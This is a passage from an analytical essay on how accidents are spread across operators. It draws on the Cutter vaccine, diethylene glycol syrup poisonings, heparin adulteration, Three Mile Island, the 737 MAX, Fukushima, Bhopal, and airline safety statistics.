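Lot 236 had 11.3 linked polio cases per 100,000 injections across the whole area where clinics used it. Some of these were probably coincidental, since polio was spreading naturally in parts of Pennsylvania, and another Wyeth lot used in the region had a rate of 4.0. Only two of the eight children paralysed after receiving lot 236 were first affected in the injected arm, and laboratories never found live virus in the lot. In their January 1956 paper, Langmuir and colleagues reported only a "strong suspicion of some explanation other than coincidence". By then, Wyeth had withdrawn the rest of the lot.

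It is hard to say whether Cutter was careless or unlucky. Peter Salk, who has an interest in defending his father's method, says that the company did not pay full attention to the instructions. Two years after the disaster, a jury heard that all five companies had struggled to inactivate the virus, and it found that Cutter had not been negligent. Cutter's lawyers had an interest in faulting the method, but evidence from the rest of the industry partly supports them. In May 1955 the head of the National Institutes of Health reported that two manufacturers had recently had trouble getting consistent results after a long run of good lots. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor 2006), a review of Offit's book on the disaster, lists among the causes an inactivation procedure that the makers did not fully understand.

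Both accounts may be right. If the margin of safety is thin, a modest lapse in filtering or testing can let live virus through, and the firm that lapses most will have the disaster. But nobody had publicly ranked Cutter below the others. Federal staff had inspected all six manufacturers' plants between July 1954 and January 1955, and the government then licensed every one. The case therefore shows how unevenly accidents can be distributed among firms that use the same method, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could have identified the dangerous firm in advance.

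On 7 May the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, recommended suspending vaccination across the country. By 27 May all six companies had accepted stricter rules, which required more testing at two critical points, including a cell-culture test of vaccine in its final containers. Regulators could impose the rules within three weeks because there were only six firms, and none of them could sell a dose without federal approval. In July the government assigned a scientist to each of the six plants. Langmuir and colleagues found no evidence against any lot released under the new standards. The pause also delayed vaccination with a vaccine that worked. In upstate New York that summer and autumn, unvaccinated children aged 6 to 10 developed paralytic polio at about five times the rate of vaccinated ones.

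### A poisonous solvent in syrups

Diethylene glycol is an industrial solvent used in antifreeze and brake fluid. In 1937 an American company used it to make a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The mixture killed 107 people, according to *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*, a study of a recent outbreak in The Gambia. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. *Diethylene glycol*, a review of the solvent's threat to combination medicines, explains that the law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

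That requirement deals with manufacturers that choose a poisonous recipe, but it does much less to keep the wrong liquid out of a safe one. Many syrups have a base of glycerin or propylene glycol, thick liquids that resemble diethylene glycol but cost more. A supplier can save money by selling diethylene glycol under either name, or a manufacturer can buy an industrial grade of glycerin or propylene glycol that contains it. If the manufacturer trusts the label on the drum, the diethylene glycol goes into the syrup.

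The body turns diethylene glycol into an acid that destroys kidney tissue. Parents and doctors often mistake the first symptoms for the child's original illness, so the child may keep taking the syrup. In many outbreaks, more than 70% of the affected children have died.

Diethylene glycol is far easier to find than a trace of live virus. It dissolves evenly, so a single spoonful is representative of the whole drum. The standard test is gas chromatography, which vaporises a sample and separates its ingredients by how fast they travel through a long tube. It can show whether a drum exceeds the usual limit of 0.1%. *Rapid screening of ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol* describes simpler, low-cost tests that staff can use outside a laboratory on both ingredients and finished syrups. A manufacturer that tests every drum before using it will therefore almost certainly catch a dangerous one.

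*Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* counts at least 15 major outbreaks on six continents since 1937, with thousands of deaths. In 2022 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia began to die of kidney failure after taking contaminated syrups. *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines* puts the combined toll at more than 300 deaths, mostly of children under five, and traces the syrups to manufacturers in India and, by some reports, Indonesia. In October 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued an alert about four syrups, which *Cough syrups* (Chopra, Attia and colleagues, 2023) lists as products of the Indian manufacturer Maiden Pharmaceuticals. *Causes and risk factors* found that Gambian children who had taken any of the four were more likely to develop kidney injury. Laboratories in Ghana,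 France and Switzerland detected the contaminating solvent in the samples. By then the syrups had passed through the manufacturer, the exporter and the importing country's controls.

Three years later, in 2025, children in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh died after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup made by Sresan Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Tamil Nadu. State laboratories found that about 46–48% of the syrup was diethylene glycol, more than 450 times the limit. The early death toll was at least 24. Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026) reported 26 deaths in November 2026, and Pahwa's *MP High Court Denies Bail To Medicine Manufacturer* (2026) reported 30 a month later.

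### Why the remedy did not reach small producers

Ignorance of the danger cannot explain contamination of nearly half, 88 years after the first disaster. Testing every delivery costs money and takes time. Skipping the tests saves both immediately and usually does no harm, because most drums are correctly labelled. A small firm may have no chromatograph and little reputation to lose. Large companies have stronger reasons to test, because their buyers and regulators ask for the results.

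Government enforcement, which is supposed to make up for firms' lack of care, is often weakest where the firms are smallest. Murtalibova, Sethi and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Spurt in Pediatric Patients with AKI in Uzbekistan*, point out that poorer countries struggle to enforce quality control as the number of drug makers grows. India's national and state governments share responsibility for thousands of medicine manufacturers, whereas the American government had to supervise six vaccine companies in 1955.

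India tightened its rules after the deaths abroad. From June 2023 it required an approved laboratory to test cough syrups before export, but it did not require this for syrups sold in India, such as Coldrif. In October 2025 WHO pointed out this gap and issued an alert about Coldrif and two other Indian syrups. The government had also rewritten its factory standards, known as Schedule M. Large manufacturers had six months from the start of 2024 to comply. Smaller ones had a year, which the government later let them extend to the end of 2025, and the children took Coldrif during that extension.

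The extension gave the most time to the firms furthest behind. This is understandable if the alternative is to close them, but it left their customers exposed for longest. The extension does not fully explain the Coldrif deaths, however, because manufacturers already had a duty to test their ingredients. India's drug controller complained after the deaths that inspectors had found firms failing to test every batch, and a new standard would not have helped much at a company that was already ignoring this duty.

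The prosecutions were still under way in late 2026. *Coldriff Cough Syrup Deaths* (Pahwa, 2026) reports that in July the Madhya Pradesh High Court granted bail to a sales representative and to the proprietor of a firm that supplied the solvent. In November the Supreme Court refused bail to Praveen Soni, a paediatrician accused of continuing to prescribe the syrup. In December the High Court refused bail to G. Ranganathan, one of the manufacturers, who had applied on medical grounds. *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026) investigates three Indian drug companies and describes a pattern of legal loopholes and slow accountability. If punishment is uncertain and takes years, it can do little to outweigh the money a manufacturer saves by buying cheap solvent.

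Hindustan Times' *Govt bans fixed-dose combo drugs with chlorpheniramine, phenylephrine for under 4yrs* (2026) reports that in August India's health ministry also restricted the use in children under four of all cold medicines combining these two drugs, including Coldrif. This should reduce young children's exposure to contaminated syrups, but it does not address the contamination itself.

These poisonings fit the timing claim better than any other case so far, because the most careful manufacturers had a cheap and reliable safeguard that still had not spread to the rest decades later. The poisonings are poor evidence about accident rates, because nobody has compared the number of outbreaks with the number of bottles that careful and less careful firms sold. A matched comparison of generic drugs from different countries is a better guide to rates.

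### Adulterated heparin

The drug heparin prevents blood clots. Manufacturers purify it from animal tissue, usually the lining of pigs' intestines, and hospitals depend on it for dialysis and heart surgery. In late 2007, American patients began having sudden reactions to it, with swollen faces and dangerously low blood pressure. Many had received heparin from Baxter, a large and long-established American company. Baxter bought the active ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories, which obtained it from a plant in Changzhou, China. That plant bought crude heparin from other Chinese suppliers.

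Investigators found that the heparin contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, which is made by chemically adding sulfate groups to a material found in animal cartilage. *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization* reports the conclusion that the contamination was deliberate, because this substance does not occur in nature. In patients' blood it triggered the release of bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and so lowers blood pressure. *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* describes experiments on rats and pigs that supported this explanation, because a drug that blocks bradykinin prevented the fall in blood pressure.

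The adulterated heparin passed the industry's routine test, which measured how strongly a sample delayed clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the test relied on the assumption that any impurity would make heparin weaker. The test could detect dilution with an inert powder, but oversulfated chondroitin sulfate also delays clotting, so a blend could reach the required strength. To find the contaminant, laboratories had to examine the molecules themselves with methods such as nuclear magnetic resonance, which identifies a substance by how its atoms respond to a magnetic field. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* reports that the contaminant produced a distinct signal even at about 5% by mass.

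The companies had used the accepted final test, but a better one would have detected the contamination. In the syrup poisonings, by contrast, a manufacturer could have detected the solvent with a test that had been standard for years.

An inspection of the Changzhou plant might have raised doubts earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledged in 2008 that it had approved the plant as a supplier without inspecting it. Its staff had confused the plant with a similarly named one that had already passed an inspection. China's drug regulator had not inspected the plant either, because it was not licensed in China as a drug manufacturer.

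It is uncertain how much an inspection would have found. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* compared crude and finished heparin and found that someone had introduced the contaminants at the first steps of preparation. If this happened at workshops earlier in Changzhou's supply chain, inspectors could have inspected a clean factory without seeing any adulteration. They would have had to ask where the crude heparin came from and whether anyone checked the workshops.

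The death toll is less certain than in the other two cases, because people who need heparin are often already very ill. The Brazilian paper gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions. *Heparin Mimetics* mentions 246 recorded deaths that were only potentially linked to the contaminant. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, think it likely that millions of American patients received contaminated heparin. Since only hundreds had reported reactions, a single hospital could easily have mistaken its few cases for ordinary allergies.

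Companies other than Baxter also failed to detect the adulteration. Recalls spread from the United States to Europe, and the contaminant was also found in Brazil. APP Pharmaceuticals, the other main American supplier, kept selling its heparin, but this alone does not show that APP was more careful. All the companies relied on much the same test, and one with a different supplier could have avoided the contaminant by luck.

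How the heparin case bears on the share claim depends on who counts as the operator. The deaths could be attributed to Baxter, whose name was on the vials and which few people would have called a laggard in 2007, or to whoever adulterated the crude heparin, among suppliers at the bottom of the industry that American patients had never heard of. Either way, Baxter's standards could protect its patients only as far down the supply chain as someone enforced them.

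## Accidents at operators with good reputations

Like Baxter, an American nuclear plant, a leading aircraft maker, Japan's largest electricity company and a big American chemical company all had good reputations before they had accidents that shook their industries. Critics of the idea that disasters happen at less careful operators pick these cases because they look like exceptions, so the cases can't be used to estimate accident rates. They are still useful for checking whether a good reputation gave any protection, and whether the operator had earned that reputation.

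### Three Mile Island

At the start of 1979 the United States had about 70 working power reactors, and there was no evidence that any had ever hurt a member of the public. By late March, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown in Pennsylvania, had been in commercial operation for three months. A local utility, Metropolitan Edison, ran it under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to BTW Media, the control-room staff had done better than the national average in the licensing process, and a fair observer would have had little reason to think the plant riskier than others.

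The reactor had two loops of water. Devanney explains that the first loop ran through the core at about 150 atmospheres, high enough to keep the water from boiling, and passed its heat to the second, which made steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, partly filled with steam, kept the first loop's pressure steady. Staff used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole loop contained.

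At 4:00 on the morning of 28 March 1979, the pump feeding the second loop failed. With nothing carrying heat away, pressure in the first loop rose until a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically (Marsh 2023, *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*). Fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown and still needs cooling. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the loop lost water through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, but the staff took it to mean that the valve was shut.

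The staff then misjudged how much water was in the loop because they relied on the level in the pressurizer. As the pressure dropped, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the loop was emptying. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding 1,000 gallons a minute. The staff had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the loop would then have no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. When they saw the high level, they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core boiled dry, and engineers later found that about half of it had melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the emergency pumps would have prevented the damage, even with the valve open, if the staff had left them alone.

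Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a similar failure occurred at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a nearly identical reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the staff interfered with the emergency pumps. But the reactor was at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes the staff stopped the leak by closing a second valve. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what their staff should do in such a case. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote internally that at full power the core would quite possibly have been uncovered, and an NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns.

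Relief valves at Babcock & Wilcox plants had stuck open nine times. One of these failures happened at Three Mile Island a year before the accident, and the utility responded by adding the indicator light that later misled operators.

The Commission's full report, *The Need For Change* (1979), calls this a lack of "closure", because people raised and studied safety problems but nobody carried them through to a solution. It attributes the staff's mistakes to the lost warnings and to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. Given all these faults, the Commission was convinced that an accident of this kind was "eventually inevitable".

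Investigators also found many problems at Metropolitan Edison. A supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit in the control room. For weeks before the accident, the pipe below the relief valve had been hot enough that the company's own procedure called for closing the second valve. The training department gave one two-hour class a year on what had gone wrong at other plants.

Metropolitan Edison looks worse than the average utility, and may have been, but the evidence shows only that it was bad in ways the regulator tolerated. The Commission investigated one plant in depth and acknowledged that it had not examined the whole industry, so nobody knows how many alarms were lit at other plants. The utility's quality control plan met the NRC's requirements, which did not cover the relief valve because it was not classed as safety equipment. The supplier and the regulator, which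 also served other utilities, were responsible for much of the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse.

The accident did very little physical harm. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, which had a strong containment building of a kind Chernobyl lacked. The Commission's report includes one projection of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the some 2 million people living within 50 miles. The American nuclear industry was no better than the Soviet one at getting warnings to the control room in time, but it had built more protection against the consequences of an accident. That difference matters more for the share claim than the fact that both countries had a serious accident.

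### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 Boeing was one of the two dominant makers of large airliners, and many countries relied on the judgement of its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing's best-selling aircraft was the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), traces the fault to Boeing's competition with Airbus. To match a new, more economical Airbus, Boeing put larger engines on a design from the 1960s. The engines' size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer,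 the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. If that sensor failed, the software could push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

A mechanic fitted a faulty second-hand sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia on 28 October 2018. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew cut the electrical power to the stabilizer, as an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had suggested. The captain left this step out of the maintenance log. The following morning, a new crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings just after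 take-off. MCAS activated four times, and all 157 people on board died.

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft best, but the company they are checking pays their salaries. When Boeing surveyed its authorised employees in 2016, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure".

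The House Committee found several points at which the danger of MCAS was visible inside Boeing:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds.
- In 2013 staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more checks and more pilot training. One of the employees authorised to represent the FAA agreed.
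- In 2015 another authorised employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single sensor.
- In March 2016 managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change.

Democratic staff wrote this report after two crashes and had strong reasons to look for fault. But the documents were written before the crashes, without the benefit of hindsight. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the aircraft complied with the regulations. If they are right, an outsider who ranked manufacturers by compliance would not have found the problem.

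#### How much blame do the airlines share?

Lion Air had been in 10 accidents, with 25 deaths, since it was founded in 1999, and the European Union had barred it from its airports from 2007 to 2016. Ethiopian Airlines had a much better reputation, and experienced American pilots had praised its training. Someone ranking airlines by reputation would therefore have expected an accident at Lion Air but not at Ethiopian.

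Lion Air's weaknesses contributed to the first crash. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists nine contributing factors from the Indonesian investigation, including the single sensor and the missing entries in the maintenance log. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) adds poor pilot training. With a complete log, mechanics might have kept the aircraft on the ground, or the next crew might at least have known about the switches.

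The cause of the second crash is more disputed. Ethiopian investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause. Flightradar24 reports that the American and French accident agencies then took the very unusual step of publishing their own comments. The American agency agreed about MCAS but wanted the probable cause to include how the crew had handled the engines and the stabilizer. The pilots had left the engines at high thrust, which made the stabilizer very hard to turn by hand after they cut its power. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says some people involved in the investigation gave more weight to the crew's performance than to the design.

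The critics are right that the crew made mistakes, and that omitting those mistakes from the official cause makes it harder to train other crews. They are less persuasive if they mean that a better airline would have been safe. Boeing's design relied on pilots recognising a failure they had never practised, amid a confusing set of warnings, and Boeing's own test pilot had struggled with it in a simulator. In 2026 Boeing accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*), and a US jury then awarded a victim's family US$29 million (CP24, 2026, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*). The admission settles who must pay, but it is weaker evidence of how much each mistake contributed to the crash.

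No American airline crashed a 737 MAX, as some people also point out, but this is very weak evidence about the pilots. American airlines had only about a fifth of the world's fleet. If every aircraft had been equally likely to crash, there would still have been a 64% chance that neither crash involved an American airline.

### Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa

Japan's largest utility, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had a more mixed reputation than Japanese engineering as a whole. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants. Its president resigned, and by the following spring it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. A careful observer might have considered the company dishonest without realizing that its Fukushima Daiichi plant was vulnerable to a tsunami.

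On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast. The reactors that were running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down as designed. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and backup generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the low-lying buildings that housed most of the generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people.

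The Onagawa plant, owned by the smaller Tohoku Electric, was about 60 kilometres nearer the epicentre and met a wave of similar height. It shut down safely. So did two other plants on the same coast:

| Plant | Owner | Ground height above sea level | Tsunami height, approximate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | Tohoku Electric | 14.8 m, about 13.8 m after the earthquake | 13 m | Safe shutdown |
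| Fukushima Daiichi, reactors 1–4 | TEPCO | 10 m | 14–15 m | Three meltdowns |
| Fukushima Daini | TEPCO | 12 m | 9 m | Safe shutdown after a struggle to restore cooling |
| Tokai | Japan Atomic Power | 8 m | 5 m | Safe shutdown |

The site at Fukushima Daiichi was originally a bluff more than 30 metres high. In the 1960s TEPCO cut it down to 10 metres, which put the reactors on firmer rock and made it cheaper to pump seawater for cooling. TEPCO expected a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on one that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. Early estimates of the tsunami height at Onagawa were also about 3 metres. But Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of Tohoku Electric who advised on the plant, knew of a huge tsunami that had struck the region in 869, and pressed for much higher ground.

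In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a large earthquake off Fukushima could cause a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions and asked a professional society to study the question further. The company gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Both care and luck seem to explain why Onagawa fared better than Fukushima Daiichi. Hirai's advice is evidence of care, because he gave it long before anyone knew the outcome. But the earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by about a metre, leaving less than a metre to spare, and only one of the plant's five outside power lines survived. TEPCO's own plants also had different outcomes under the same management. Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres from Daiichi, narrowly escaped a catastrophe; the wave was lower there, and one outside power line survived.

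Lipscy, Kushida and Incerti (2013), in *The Fukushima disaster and Japan's nuclear plant vulnerability in comparative perspective*, made the kind of comparison that was missing after Three Mile Island. They studied the Japanese plants hit by the tsunami and identified three features that mattered most early in the crisis: the plant's elevation, the height of its sea wall, and the position and condition of its backup generators. They then collected this information for 89 coastal nuclear plants around the world, and the height of the highest waves recorded near them.

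Japanese plants were relatively badly protected by international standards, although protection varied widely both inside and outside Japan. Older plants and those belonging to the largest utilities appeared especially exposed. By this measure TEPCO lagged on safety, and anyone who took its size as a sign of safety would have been misled. Outsiders could have collected most of the figures before 2011, but the researchers chose the measure after Fukushima had shown which features to look at. Someone ranking plants in 2010 might have concentrated on earthquake protection, and Fukushima's safety systems seem to have largely withstood the earthquake.

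An earlier flood in France had hinted at the danger to Fukushima. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant and disabled some of its safety equipment, and the French then reviewed flood protection at their other plants. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) faults TEPCO, Fukushima's operator, and the Japanese regulator for falling short of international best practice. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Kingston's *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* quotes the head of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, who told parliament in 2012 that while global standards improved, Japan had wasted its time "coming up with excuses" for not meeting them.

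These judgements all came after the accident. PreventionWeb also blames weak regulation and an ineffective safety culture at TEPCO, but warns that such problems are "far from unique to Japan". Japan was considered a safe country when the Western industry dismissed Chernobyl as a Soviet problem, a habit that Common Dreams (2021) criticises.

### Bhopal

Union Carbide was one of the largest chemical companies in the United States, and it owned just over half of an Indian subsidiary that made pesticides in Bhopal. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous pesticide ingredient, escaped from a storage tank there and drifted over the surrounding neighbourhoods. The state government counted 3,787 deaths. Many estimates that include later deaths are above 15,000, which makes Bhopal the worst industrial accident in history.

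Water had got into the tank. It reacted with the methyl isocyanate and released heat, which sped up the reaction until the pressure forced the gas out. The plant had several defences against this:

- A refrigeration unit should have kept the liquid cold enough to slow the reaction. Managers had shut it down months earlier.
- A scrubber should have neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda. It was on standby, and it was too small for a leak of this size.
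- A flare should have burned off what remained, but workers had disconnected it for repairs.
- Water jets could have absorbed some of the gas, but they did not reach high enough.

Union Carbide has long argued that a disgruntled worker put the water in deliberately. Others blame botched pipe washing. The dispute matters for deciding guilt but much less for judging how the plant was run, since the defences were supposed to work whatever the source of the water.

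Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, in West Virginia. That plant had computerised monitoring, whereas workers at Bhopal relied on manual gauges and often noticed a leak when their eyes began to sting. The Bhopal plant was losing money, and its managers had cut the crew of the methyl isocyanate unit from 12 to 6. A ranking by plant rather than by company would have put Bhopal well below Institute.

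Before the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, Union Carbide had most of the information it needed to judge its Bhopal plant less safe than its plant in Institute, West Virginia. A phosgene leak killed a worker at Bhopal in 1981. The next year a team from the American parent company inspected the plant and listed 61 hazards, 30 of them major. Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist, published repeated warnings of a disaster from 1982 onwards. In September 1984 an internal safety report warned that a runaway reaction could occur in the methyl isocyanate tanks at Institute. Nobody sent that report to Bhopal, although the same company controlled both plants.

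Bhopal is therefore good evidence for the claim about less careful operators' share of accidents if the operator is the plant, but evidence against trusting reputation if the operator is the company. The Institute plant had safety problems too. In August 1985, after Union Carbide had spent millions of dollars on improvements there, a leak of a different chemical sent about 135 people to hospital.

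### Would any operator have failed?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had contributed to the Commission's work on Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have disasters no matter who runs them. He therefore thought that rankings of operators miss the main problem. These technologies are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that staff cannot readily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that people have no time to stop and think. In such a system, small failures will sooner or later combine in an unexpected way and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the result a normal accident. Good management can delay it, but extra safety devices may make matters worse, because each one adds more parts that can interact.

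A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, was more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, all complex and fast-moving, and found remarkably few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited habits such as constant training, backup for people and equipment, treating small errors as warnings, and letting the person who knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank.

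Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, has used earlier warnings to argue that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. The accident seems to fit Perrow's theory, since a stuck valve, a misleading light and a rising water level confused everyone. But a normal accident has to be a surprise, and people had described this combination of failures in detail after Davis-Besse. The Commission called the accident inevitable because of particular faults in training and communication, which it thought could be changed.

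The other cases fit Perrow's idea of a normal accident even less well. The 737 MAX crashes began with one sensor, and the sequence from there to a dive was short enough that a Boeing employee had asked about it in 2015. At Fukushima, a single flood disabled equipment that was supposed to be independent. Perrow himself did not count Bhopal as a normal accident, and blamed managers who had not tried very hard.

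Perrow's warning about safety devices is much better supported. MCAS was added to correct a handling problem, and the light at Three Mile Island was added because a valve had stuck earlier. In both cases, the people who added the device had not thought enough about what would happen if it gave or received false information.

The four disasters fit the Berkeley group's account fairly well, since each organisation stopped pursuing a known problem. But it is easy to make any disaster fit, because critics can say after an accident that the organisation was never highly reliable, which is circular labelling again. The Berkeley group also picked organisations that already had good records, so the habits it described may also be common among organisations that later fail. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tried a harder test, using the American system for controlling nuclear weapons. The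 system had money, discipline, backups and a strong fear of accidents, so by the Berkeley group's standards it should have done well. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, but Sagan found a long series of close calls, some of which the military had hidden or explained away. He concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth.

These findings are compatible. Onagawa shows that an organisation's good decision can prevent a meltdown, while Sagan's close calls suggest that even a very careful organisation cannot be relied on forever. The careful operators' risk is therefore lower than everyone else's but too high to ignore, as in the earlier example where the careful three had a 3% yearly chance of disaster.

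### Could anyone have known?

Bhopal was the easiest of the four to identify in advance. A worker had died, a journalist had written about the danger, and the parent company's inspectors had listed the hazards. At Fukushima, outsiders could have compared the height of the ground with the region's history of tsunamis, if they had thought to. In both cases, the operator's size or its parent's good name helped hide that it was less careful than its peers.

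Boeing is harder to classify. Its 2015 agreement to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases was public, but the more serious evidence of trouble was internal. In its 2016 survey, conducted before the crashes, 39% of respondents reported pressure, whereas the survey on Snorre Alpha did not reveal the problems there. Without the same survey at Airbus, however, there is no way to tell whether 39% was unusually bad. Boeing fell below its own earlier standards and those its customers expected, but this does not show that it was behind its competitors.

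Three Mile Island is the least certain case. An inspector could have counted the alarms and noticed the hot pipe, but might have found similar things at other plants. Metropolitan Edison is the most likely of the four operators to have been an ordinary one that happened to have an accident.

In every case an engineer, an auditor or a team running a computer model had described the danger beforehand. Such warnings are less useful than they seem, because large organisations receive many of them, most come to nothing, and nobody has counted the ones that safe operators ignored. But an inspector could count, before any accident, how many reported faults at each operator are still unresolved after a year, without having to guess which ones will matter. That would require access to internal records, which the public did not have at any of these operators and even the FAA did not fully have at Boeing.

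## Accident rates compared across operators

Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX, Fukushima and Bhopal show that disasters can happen at operators with good reputations, but measuring how often they happen requires accident rates for a whole industry. Researchers have calculated these rates most thoroughly for airlines, whose fatal crashes are hard to hide. There is also one large comparison of generic drugs, the cheaper copies that other firms may sell once a medicine's patent has run out.

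### Deaths per flight and deaths per boarding

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has compared airlines' safety records since the 1970s. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Barnett and Alexander Wang explain why the usual measures mislead. Measuring accidents per hour flown makes long flights look safe, since most crashes happen near take-off or landing. Counting fatal accidents gives a crash that kills 1 passenger in 300 the same weight as one that kills everybody.

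Their own measure is the probability that someone who picks a flight at random will die on it:

Q = V / N

*N* is the number of flights, and *V* is the sum of the proportions of passengers killed in each crash. If 8 million flights include one crash that kills every passenger, one that kills half and one that kills a tenth, *V* is 1.6 and the death risk per flight, *V*/*N*, is 1 in 5 million.

An alternative is to divide deaths by boardings. Barnett long resisted this measure because a full airliner that hits a mountain adds three times as many deaths as one that is a third full, although the flying was equally bad. He accepted it in *Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2018). In 2008–2017, aircraft in fatal accidents carried an average of 62 passengers, compared with 102 on scheduled flights in general, so the risk per flight exaggerated the danger to a typical passenger. Deaths per boarding better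 measure the harm done, but the risk per flight is still the better guide to how well airlines avoid crashes.

### Countries in three tiers

MIT News' *Study* summarises the latest figures, which Barnett and Jan Reig Torra published in 2024. From 2018 to 2022, one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide. Barnett and Reig Torra divide countries into three tiers. The risk of death per boarding was about 1 in 80 million in both the first tier, which includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, and the second, which includes India, Brazil and Thailand. In the third tier, which covers all other countries, it was about 1 in 2.2 million, 36.5 times as high as in the first.

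The third tier's share of the deaths also follows from these figures. If a fraction *s* of all boardings took place there, the world's risk was (1 + 35.5*s*) in 80 million. This equals 1 in 13.7 million when *s* is about 14%, which gives the third tier about 85% of the deaths. Both the rate claim and the share claim therefore hold at the level of countries.

These figures also give some support to the timing claim. Risk in the third tier is now roughly what it was worldwide around 2000. It has been halving about as fast as the leaders' risk, so these countries are getting much safer but not catching up in relative terms.

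However, Barnett and Reig Torra based their tiers on countries' safety records, which is a form of circular labelling. Barnett's figures for 2008–2017 suggest how much this matters. With countries grouped by economic development, the poorest group had 22 times the risk per boarding of the richest. Barnett then moved China and Eastern Europe into the safest group because their records were unusually good, and the gap grew to 28 times. Sorting by results increased the gap by about a quarter, but it was already large without that sorting.

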